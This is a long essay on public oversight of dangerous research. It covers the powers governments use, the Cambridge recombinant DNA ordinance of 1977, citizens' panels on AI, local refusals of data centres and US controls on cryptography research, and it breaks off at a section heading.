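# Public Oversight of Dangerous AI Research: Who Can Fund, Condition or Stop It

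## What public oversight of research is and what powers it uses

Public oversight of research is how legislatures, government agencies, courts and sometimes voters decide which research may go ahead, on what terms, and what may happen to its results. Most of it is routine. Agencies check that grant money goes where the applicant promised, and ethics committees check that volunteers in a drug trial know what they have agreed to. A smaller and more contested part deals with research that might hurt people who have nothing to do with it. Since the 1970s governments have faced that problem in genetics, cryptography, embryo research and the study of dangerous pathogens. They now face it in artificial intelligence, where private companies pay for most of the research.

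### Three ways research can do harm

Dangerous research is research with a real chance of causing serious harm to people outside the project. The harm can come from an accident during the work, from misuse of the results, or from a product that is itself dangerous.

An accident happens while the work is under way, as when a modified virus infects a laboratory worker who then carries it home. The most extreme worry of this kind came from physics. Before new colliders at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva began smashing heavy nuclei together, a few experts thought the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought this impossible. The colliders ran without causing any such disaster.

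In misuse, the laboratory may have done everything right, but someone else uses its results to do damage. Dual-use research is the usual name for research done for a good purpose whose results could also cause serious harm.

A dangerous product is what the researchers set out to make. It can do harm even if nobody steals it or breaks a rule, because its makers do not fully understand or control it.

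*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) proposes different safeguards for three risks from AI research. It recommends tests before release for chemistry, biology or hacking tools that make it easier for someone to cause harm with an AI agent; firm limits and human checkpoints for agents that start physical experiments in remote-controlled laboratories; and monitoring of training data and AI-made changes to AI systems when a system's output goes into training its successors. Separate safeguards are sensible because one that works against one kind of harm is often useless against another. For example, a sealed room with good air filters will contain a virus but won't stop someone from following published instructions for making it.

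### Five powers, and whom each one misses

Governments most readily oversee research through funding. They can refuse to pay for it, or pay only on certain conditions. A funding condition is a rule that binds researchers only because they, or their institution, accept money from the body that sets it. A legislature can also add a clause to a budget law, called an appropriations rider, that forbids spending public money on a named activity. These tools are quick and need no police, but they don't reach people who pay for their own research. In the United States, for example, the main federal rules on experiments with human subjects cover research that federal agencies conduct or support. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to study the effect on their moods, and those rules did not apply because the company ran and paid for the experiment itself.

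Licensing legally requires people to get permission before doing certain work, whoever pays for it. A British scientist who wants to experiment on a live mouse needs a personal licence, a licence for the project and a licensed building to do it in. The same rules apply to drug companies and universities. Licensing doesn't cover work in other countries or work that falls outside the legal definition. It also requires a regulator with enough expertise to tell a good application from a bad one.

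A ban applies to the same people as licensing, but does not require the government to judge each case. A moratorium is a temporary ban on one kind of research, imposed by law or by a funder's order, or agreed among scientists. How well a ban works depends heavily on its wording. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the example of attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which lawmakers drafted so clumsily that researchers could work around them. Like a licence, a ban applies only within the country that issues it.

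Governments can try to control publication instead. They can do this easily with their own employees and contractors, who sign secrecy agreements. To stop anyone else, they usually need a prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance, and US courts rarely allow one. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case some months later, after other people had published much the same information. As that case showed, controlling publication doesn't prevent others from rediscovering the information independently. It also doesn't affect researchers who never meant to publish. US courts have extended free-speech protection to computer code too, which further weakens this power over software.

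Export controls require permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They apply to both companies and universities. Under US rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office can count as an export. But the US rules largely exempt published work and basic research intended for publication. They also do not restrict what a company does with its own technology inside the United States, as long as it does not share that technology with foreigners.

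In Europe, constitutional law limits these powers. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 allows limits on this freedom if they have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact and are proportionate to their aim, and Article 3 bans the reproductive cloning of human beings. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

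Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives stronger protection. Article 5 makes research and teaching free and gives parliament no general permission to restrict them by statute, as it does for ordinary speech. German courts therefore accept a restriction only if it protects another constitutional value, such as life, health or human dignity. In practice, parliament still has considerable room to regulate research. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's strict law on genetic engineering on such grounds. The United States has no equivalent clause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an implicit bargain there, in place since the early postwar years, under which government supports research and leaves it largely autonomous.

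### Four points at which review can act

A public body can use its powers over a research project only at the proposal stage, during the work, at publication or at release.

Reviewing a proposal is the least disruptive form of oversight because nobody has yet bought equipment or staked a career on the result, and a funder can say no. Many countries leave much of this to institutional review by a committee at the university or hospital where the work will happen. But reviewers have only a description to judge, since nobody has done the work yet.

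Once the work begins, oversight means inspections, safety procedures, records, and the right to stop an experiment that has gone wrong. This stage matters most for accidents, while the most important stage for misuse is publication, when a journal editor, a funder or a security agency can ask the researchers to leave something out, although several people already know it by then.

Release is when the product of research itself leaves the laboratory, such as when a modified crop is planted in a field, a medicine goes on sale or an AI model becomes available to users. Most product law applies at this point. A drug company may study a compound for years, but it may not sell the medicine until a regulator approves it. This works well when the danger begins with customers using the product. It works less well for AI, because a company can use a finished model internally, including for further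 research, months before releasing it or without releasing it at all. A review required only before release does not cover that internal use.

Publication is not much of a checkpoint for AI either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the developers of 80 out of 95 notable models from 2025 did not release their training code. Several leading companies no longer disclose the size of their models or how much data they used to train them. Journal editors cannot hold back research that is never submitted to them, so any check has to come at the proposal stage or during the work itself. When a company spends its own money, no public body sees the proposal or the work unless a law requires it.

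### Who should decide

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case for leaving the decision to scientists in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asks the reader to imagine a group of helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces to work on alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a full duplicate set, the group does hardly better than its best member. The method that works is to put everyone around one puzzle, in sight of each other, so that whenever one helper places a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. A supervisor who gave all the orders would reduce the group to the ability of one person.

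In Polanyi's account, scientists coordinate by reading each other's results and each choosing the problem he or she is best placed to solve. Each understands only a small part of science but can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgments produce a common standard for awarding posts, grants and journal space. Polanyi argues that an official who steers research toward public benefit breaks this mechanism and gets little in return, because nobody can tell in advance where the benefits will come from.

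His best evidence for that last point is his own failure to predict an application. On a BBC panel show in January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

He accepted that a society might stop whole branches of research, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics for twenty-five years, and denied only that it could guide the rest toward chosen ends. His argument is therefore much stronger against planning than against prohibition. The bomb is also an awkward example for a defender of self-government, because if two such well-informed men could not foresee the use, they could not have foreseen the danger.

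Polanyi's own text supports a more serious objection. He wrote that he had "merely set aside" the vast amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. His mechanism depends on researchers who choose their own problems and publish what they find. A company that assigns the projects and keeps the results secret doesn't meet those conditions, so it cannot use his argument to justify being left alone.

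Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued the other side in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He started from the premise that which questions are worth asking depends on what people care about rather than being settled by nature, and that scientists have no special authority over what other people should care about. The usual reply is that the public good will follow if society pays scientists and does not interfere. Dale Jamieson, reviewing the book for Issues in Science and Technology in *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002), pointed out that defence lawyers and business executives say the same about their own work, and that most of us no longer believe it when other professions say it.

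Kitcher did not want research decided by opinion poll, though. As Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, explains, he rejects both a science answerable only to itself and a "vulgar democracy" of untutored majorities. His alternative is "well-ordered science", and it goes roughly like this:

1. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts, listen to each other and revise what they want, aiming at agreement.
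2. Impartial experts estimate how likely research is to deliver it.
3. A disinterested arbitrator turns the wishes and the estimates into several possible research agendas.
4. The deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the wishes of the community.

This assembly does not have to meet, because science is well ordered if actual policy matches what the assembly would have chosen. Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, limits public control to the research agenda and the applications of the results, and excludes research methods.

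Kitcher's imaginary assembly could vote for anything. He hoped it would protect the worst off and keep some money for research driven by pure curiosity, but Jamieson saw nothing in the procedure to guarantee either, and suggested that the deliberators might well drop particle physics for a war on ageing. Kitcher has to accept that result unless he judges decisions by some standard other than the procedure. Arnon Keren goes further in *Kitcher on well-ordered science*, arguing that neither Kitcher's reasons nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify the ideal. Jamieson also complained that the book covered privately sponsored research too briefly, a gap that Polanyi also left.

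In practice, disputes about who decides are cruder than either theory. In 2026 the White House proposed to let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), thousands of scientists objected, including several Nobel laureates. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the change was necessary because fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas. Polanyi would have strongly opposed the plan. Kitcher probably wouldn't like it either, since a choice made by an appointee involves no more informed public deliberation than one made by a reviewer.

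### Collingridge's dilemma

Public oversight must settle when to act as well as who decides. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a trap now named after him. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his short version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". It goes on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Early on, a technology is still taking shape, but its effects appear only after people have built products from it and adjusted their lives around them. By then, the people whose factories, jobs or purchases depend on the technology will resist changing it.

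*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews the decades since Collingridge wrote and finds that regulators often caught up with new technologies, which would be impossible if his dilemma held literally. He had drawn mostly on nuclear power, pollution and the car. With cars, regulators cut emissions after millions of polluting vehicles were already on the road. They could do this because the chemistry of exhaust was familiar even when the engines were new.

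The same article sorts risks by how much people know about them and how much control they have. The risks of research are poorly understood, since it often disturbs some natural process for the first time. But people have a good deal of control over them, because public funders review the proposals, a moratorium is possible, and the researchers are a small group who know each other. The article cites early genetic engineering and the colliders as cases where risks were assessed first and no catastrophe followed, but says this may have been luck.

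The article's other list, which includes AI, is of fields whose names cover so many different activities that any rule risks hitting the wrong ones. The article dates from the mid-2010s, during a US funding halt on certain virus experiments, and its optimism about research depends on public money. It accounts for private funding by arguing that private researchers tend to follow the example of public agencies, which is plausible where those agencies pay for most of the research in a field.

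### Who pays for AI research

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the US government's own count of spending on AI research across federal agencies. The European Commission's *Keeping European industry and science at the forefront of AI* (2025) sets out plans to double yearly AI spending in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Stanford HAI compares public contracts and grants for AI with private investment.

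| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research, actual | $3.9 billion | fiscal 2024 | National Science and Technology Council |
| US federal AI research, estimated | $4.2 billion | fiscal 2025 | National Science and Technology Council |
| US federal AI research, requested | $2.8 billion | fiscal 2026 | National Science and Technology Council |
| Horizon Europe spending on AI, planned | over €3 billion | per year | European Commission |
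| European public contracts for AI | $3.7 billion | 2013–2024, total | Stanford HAI |
| US public contracts and grants for AI | $20.4 billion | 2013–2024, total | Stanford HAI |
| US private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | 2025 alone | Stanford HAI |

The rows measure different things over different periods, so a ratio between them would look more precise than it is. The 2026 figure for the United States is also only the president's request, which Congress can ignore. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026 and Congress provided $8.75 billion. For 2027, the administration has requested $1.2 billion for AI across the Department of Energy, according to Government Executive (2026). The $5 billion that Kratsios announced to the House committee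 is for using AI in science, not for research on AI itself.

In one year, private investment in AI in the United States was about fourteen times what the government had put into AI contracts and grants over twelve years.

Private investment, however, counts money that goes into AI companies, which may spend it on salespeople rather than research. The capital spending that the largest technology companies announce pays for data centres, chips and power equipment. Companies can use the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions, so a capital budget includes a great deal that is not research. It also leaves out researchers' salaries.

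Counting models avoids some of this. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's survey, or 91.6%. Universities made one, and companies and universities made five more together. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a census, but no plausible correction would change the finding that companies made most of them. A condition on research grants could reach the university's model and perhaps the five joint ones, but to reach the companies' 87, a government needs a power that does not depend on who pays for the research.

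## Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976

In February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), passed a law that applied to everyone doing genetic engineering in the city, whoever paid for the work. Congress was trying to do the same for the whole country, but failed. The council took most of its law from the report of a panel of eight residents, none of whom did biological research.

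### The scientists' pause

The technique at issue was recombinant DNA, in which scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they had enzymes that cut DNA at precise points and left ends that could join to matching ends on other DNA. This let them insert a gene from a toad or a virus into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

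*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) traces the alarm to 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a New York microbiologist, telephoned to warn him against putting such genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later a conference of molecular biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

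In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. No law backed this moratorium. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

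About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. Berg drew up the guest list. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file nothing until the conference was over. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter calling for public participation in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed it. On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on a statement the organisers had written overnight, and only four or five people voted against it. Under the statement, most work could resume with precautions matched to the guessed risk of each experiment, but some experiments would stay off limits.

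The two kinds of precaution were physical containment, which relied on the laboratory's barriers and procedures, and biological containment, which used organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted its statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice of their environmental assessment. But Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, objected that most of the people who wrote them already used the technique or planned to. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, had insisted on holding a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, and many scientists resented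 this.

### The moratorium and the panel

Cambridge held its own hearing on the day the guidelines came out. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and a local weekly had put the plan on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, welcomed another dispute with the university. At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Harvard and MIT agreed to the moratorium, which the council later extended by three months and then by another 30 days.

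The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutrals, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others had wanted scientists, but the scientists were the ones in dispute, and he doubted he could find any who had not already made up their minds. He instead picked residents from different backgrounds, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor who ran a business, a doctor who specialised in infections, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital board.

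Sullivan asked them only whether research at the P3 level in Cambridge might harm public health. They could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees. The city's health commissioner was to be chairman, but he gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

They met for more than four months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses included NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Cambridge Day compares the process to a jury trial, with each side arguing its case before people who had no stake in it.

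### How the members judged technical claims

Sheldon Krimsky, one of the eight members, described their reasoning in a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article. The members could not repeat anyone's experiments, but they could ask what each reassurance was based on. Often the basis was an analogy, a deduction from evolutionary theory or a long extrapolation from a few results. Some members also doubted that results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in ordinary laboratory use. Because the NIH had concentrated on quick infections, they also asked about agents that might take years to cause illness.

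Sensible people judge any expert this way, but it shows only which claims lack support, not whether they are false. The members' claim that laboratory strains might be dangerous also had little evidence behind it.

Their unanimous report allowed P3 research to go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra rules. The most important required every P3 experiment to use an "EK2" host, a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Laboratories also had to write a safety manual, train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether any had colonized workers' intestines. A community representative would sit on each institution's safety committee, and a new city committee would oversee them all.

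Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought these precautions would have been enough for P4 work. Daniel Hayes, the panel's chairman, replied that experiments then done at P4 might later move down to P3, and that the rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports both remarks. Meselson nevertheless praised the panel, as did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

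Waiting had little effect on Harvard because its P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977, while MIT already had some P3 laboratories ready to use.

### Who had to obey

The council voted 9–0 for the ordinance on 7 February 1977, after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered "all recombinant DNA experiments in the City of Cambridge". It set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the health commissioner close the laboratory. It also prohibited any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with an EK2 host.

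The NIH guidelines were a funding condition. At first they applied only to research that the NIH supported, but other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the research they paid for. A Harvard biologist with an NIH grant had to follow them wherever the laboratory was. A company with no federal money could legally ignore them in most of the country, but not in Cambridge. Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) makes this explicit by defining a "person" to include corporations and partnerships. It also keeps the last version of the guidelines in force in the city if the NIH ever abolishes them.

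The ordinance's weakness was that it applied only within the city. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the panel's proposals through, pointed this out on the night of the vote, saying that scientists who couldn't do the work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Dalton quotes this in *City Council Approves DNA Research* as her argument for regulating the work instead of banning it.

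### Why Congress did not follow

Only a federal law could have dealt with Belmont. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that extending the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research would require a new law. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* counts twelve bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977–78. Some would have required licences for laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research altogether until someone had assessed the risk. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill proposed a national commission. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a more modest House proposal, which would have applied the NIH's safety requirements to private work for two years.

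One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee. Neither reached a vote on the floor.

The scientists' lobbying was one reason. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of those who had first raised the alarm now believed the work could be done safely and were fighting the strictest provisions. Their change of mind had some basis, because specialists in infection had by then explained how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could turn into an epidemic germ. The scientists who wrote the guidelines had consulted too few of these specialists.

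A second quarrel was over pre-emption, or whether the federal law should override stricter state and local rules. Harvard wanted it to. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened pre-emption, and Harvard's lobbyist then drafted a rival bill at a committee chairman's request. People who liked what Cambridge had done opposed pre-emption just as strongly, so a bill could lose supporters either way. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds that the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee disliked each other.

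Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, suggest that the promise of products such as human insulin may have outweighed the worries. That can't be the full explanation, because laboratory-made insulin was announced in September 1978, a year after Kennedy put off action on his bill.

### Voluntary compliance and looser rules

Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. It gives no figures, and reliable ones would probably have been hard to produce without inspections. Many companies also sent their plans to the NIH for approval. They had reason to cooperate while Congress was considering stricter rules, and the guidelines became easier to follow as the NIH relaxed them.

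The government looked for other ways to influence private laboratories. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes one, in which the Patent Office would handle an application faster if the applicant certified that it had followed the guidelines. A company that didn't want a quick patent would still have been free to ignore the guidelines.

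Revising the guidelines took until the end of 1978 because the NIH had not written a procedure for changing them. The new version exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and was easier to change. The advisory committee also gained fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists. In 1980 the NIH eased the rules for E. coli K-12, the host in about 80% of experiments, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. The scientists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The committee voted 17–3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

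Cambridge's ordinance accepted NIH amendments, but experiments that the NIH had moved to a lower containment level needed approval from the city committee. When companies began to plan factories, the council revived the citizen panel, and in 1981 it added rules aimed mainly at private manufacturers. These included annual inspections of large plants and health checks for employees, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The rules did not keep companies away. Biogen, a Swiss biotechnology company, opened a laboratory in the city in 1982, and Vellucci came to the ribbon-cutting. *From Controversy to Cure* quotes him as now having "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes".

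### Did the panel govern, or ratify?

Krimsky saw the panel as proof that citizens can master a technical dispute and reach a thoughtful decision. A sceptic would answer that the scientists had already written the rules. The NIH guidelines made up most of the ordinance, and Hayes said that the panel took its additions from other groups' reports. The EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study. Time's *Doomsday* called the result "only slightly more strict" than the NIH's version.

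The sceptic is right that the panel invented almost none of the science and that its extra caution about E. coli K-12 turned out to be unnecessary. But much of the caution in the NIH guidelines, which experts wrote, also turned out to be unnecessary.

Besides containment levels, the panel and the council had to decide whether companies would be bound, who would inspect, what the penalties for violations would be and whether outsiders would sit on the safety committees. The NIH could not bind companies, and the scientists at Asilomar had not wanted outsiders involved. The panel and the council made real choices on these matters, and those choices lasted longer than most of the technical rules. I think they are a better test of whether laypeople governed than the containment levels are, and they show that laypeople did govern.

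Park and Thacher point out that a determined minority of local scientists opposed the research, so the panel's members always had an expert to set against the other experts. Other panels may not have that help. Park and Thacher also warn that the selection of members depended on one official's good faith. The question before the panel was narrow. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, complains that the debate dealt almost entirely with accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. The panel itself wrote that the ethics of genetic research went beyond its charge.

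### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Organisers of citizens' panels on AI have mostly chosen members more carefully than Sullivan did, and given them much less power. In 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator and a group of health researchers ran two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 members each. Over five days the jurors heard from experts and considered whether to accept less accurate AI systems if their decisions could be explained. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator used the findings in its guidance to organisations.

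Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen residents in 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council. They met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for European AI policy. By then, EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

Companies have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3. Also in 2023, Meta and Stanford University convened about 1,500 people in four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most participants accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot.

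These exercises suggest that ordinary people can give considered answers about AI, which Cambridge had already made plausible. None of them tested whether the public can control AI research, because the participants discussed how products should behave and where to use them, not whether a laboratory should run a particular experiment. In Cambridge, the research stopped while the panel met, and the council was going to vote on the panel's report. Harvard and MIT therefore had good reason to send strong witnesses and answer awkward questions. A company that convenes its own assembly can ignore the recommendations and continue its work.

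### Refusing a data centre

Local governments do have one binding power over AI, which is to refuse permission for data centres. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre proposals for a year. Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a proposal that December, and Madison, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause in January 2026. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that such opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Some members of Congress have since proposed a national moratorium.

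Like the Cambridge ordinance, a refusal of planning permission for a data centre applies regardless of who funds it. But residents usually object to the water use, electricity use and noise, and a council that refuses permission for those reasons is not making a decision about research. Many data centres would run no AI research, and others would combine it with work for customers.

A developer can also go elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large project called Project Blue, which would have needed city water. The developer redesigned the cooling to use less water and continued outside the city limits, and in December state regulators approved its power supply agreement. This is the same problem Ackermann had with Belmont, and it is worse for AI because a researcher can use a computer a thousand miles away, while a biologist has to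 be in the room with the bacteria.

If enough places refused at once, they could still slow AI research as a whole, because training the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which would become scarcer and more expensive. But the companies would decide what to cut, and they might well keep the riskiest research and ration their customers' access instead.

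## Cryptography research and the US government, 1977 to 2000

Cambridge's rules did not apply in the next town. The US government faced a harder version of this problem with cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, because a cryptographer can work almost anywhere with a pencil and a computer. Until the 1970s this hardly mattered, because most people who worked seriously on codes worked for governments. In the United States, they usually worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

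In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it, now called RSA after their initials. Such codes can protect bank transfers as well as hide a foreign army's messages, and the NSA feared that it would no longer be able to read what it intercepted.

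### A warning about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warned it by letter that authors might break the law by publishing cryptography papers in its journals or presenting them at a symposium at Cornell University that October. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations required a licence to export weapons and technical data about them, and listed encryption equipment as a weapon. On Meyer's reading, an article in a journal with foreign subscribers was an export.

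Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA. When reporters found out, the agency said he had written on his own initiative.

The letter had some effect anyway, although prosecutors charged nobody. The MIT group had offered to mail its report to any Scientific American reader who sent a stamped envelope, but it held back the copies for several months while lawyers considered the matter. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university could defend him but might not be able to protect his students, so Hellman presented their papers at Cornell himself.

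In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint where they stopped private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas. The government left the regulations unchanged, and researchers worried about them for two years before the public learned of the advice in 1980.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a firmer power. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects to publication, the office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order binds even inventors who have never taken public money, and anyone who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to two years.

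In the spring of 1978 the NSA obtained two such orders. One was against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and the other was against Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler with their own money. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the office lifted that order within about two months. It lifted the order against Nicolai's group in October.

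The government can impose a secrecy order only on people who apply for patents, and the order comes too late if the inventor has already published. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office imposed one on three researchers in Israel, including Adi Shamir, for a method of proving one's identity. They had already lectured on it in several countries. The office soon withdrew the order, with the NSA's help.

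### The National Science Foundation's grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of the academic work, so the obvious way for the government to control it was to attach conditions to the funding. In the mid-1970s, National Security Agency (NSA) officials told NSF staff that the law gave the NSA control over cryptography research, but they could not name the law when asked. Under a compromise between the agencies, the NSA could comment on the technical quality of proposals, but the NSF would decide which to fund.

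The issue returned in 1980, when the foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of his next project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected because the NSA might then classify his results. After protests from other researchers and a meeting at the White House, the foundation agreed to pay.

This was the government's best chance to restrict the research through funding, and it failed partly because government agencies had different aims. The foundation existed to support open science and had little reason to help another agency restrict it. Even a strict funding condition would not have applied to companies such as IBM or to anyone working abroad.

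### Voluntary review before publication

In January 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, gave an unusual public speech arguing that open publication on cryptography could damage national security. He wanted a law that would let the government review papers before they were published. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

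In 1981 the group rejected a compulsory system and proposed a voluntary one as an experiment. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publishing. The agency would reply quickly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author could publish regardless. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would harm the field and that the NSA had not shown that publication did any damage.

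Many authors never took part, and some sent their papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, which left no practical way to hold anything back.

In 1989, an employer's cooperation did little to help the NSA keep a paper from the public. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, had designed two new ciphers, and the company submitted his paper on them to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

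### Export controls on software

Export controls lasted longest and had the most effect on the encryption people used. In the 1990s American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used spare time on about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days.

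The controls covered publication as well as sales. Under the rules that the Commerce Department took over in 1996, putting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions against foreigners downloading it. Exporting a program on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting the same program on paper generally did not (Fletcher 1999, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*). Supporters of PGP, a popular free encryption program, therefore printed its source code in books, shipped the books to Europe legally and scanned them there. By then prosecutors had investigated PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, for three years over its earlier spread online and had dropped the case without charging him.

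### Bernstein and Junger

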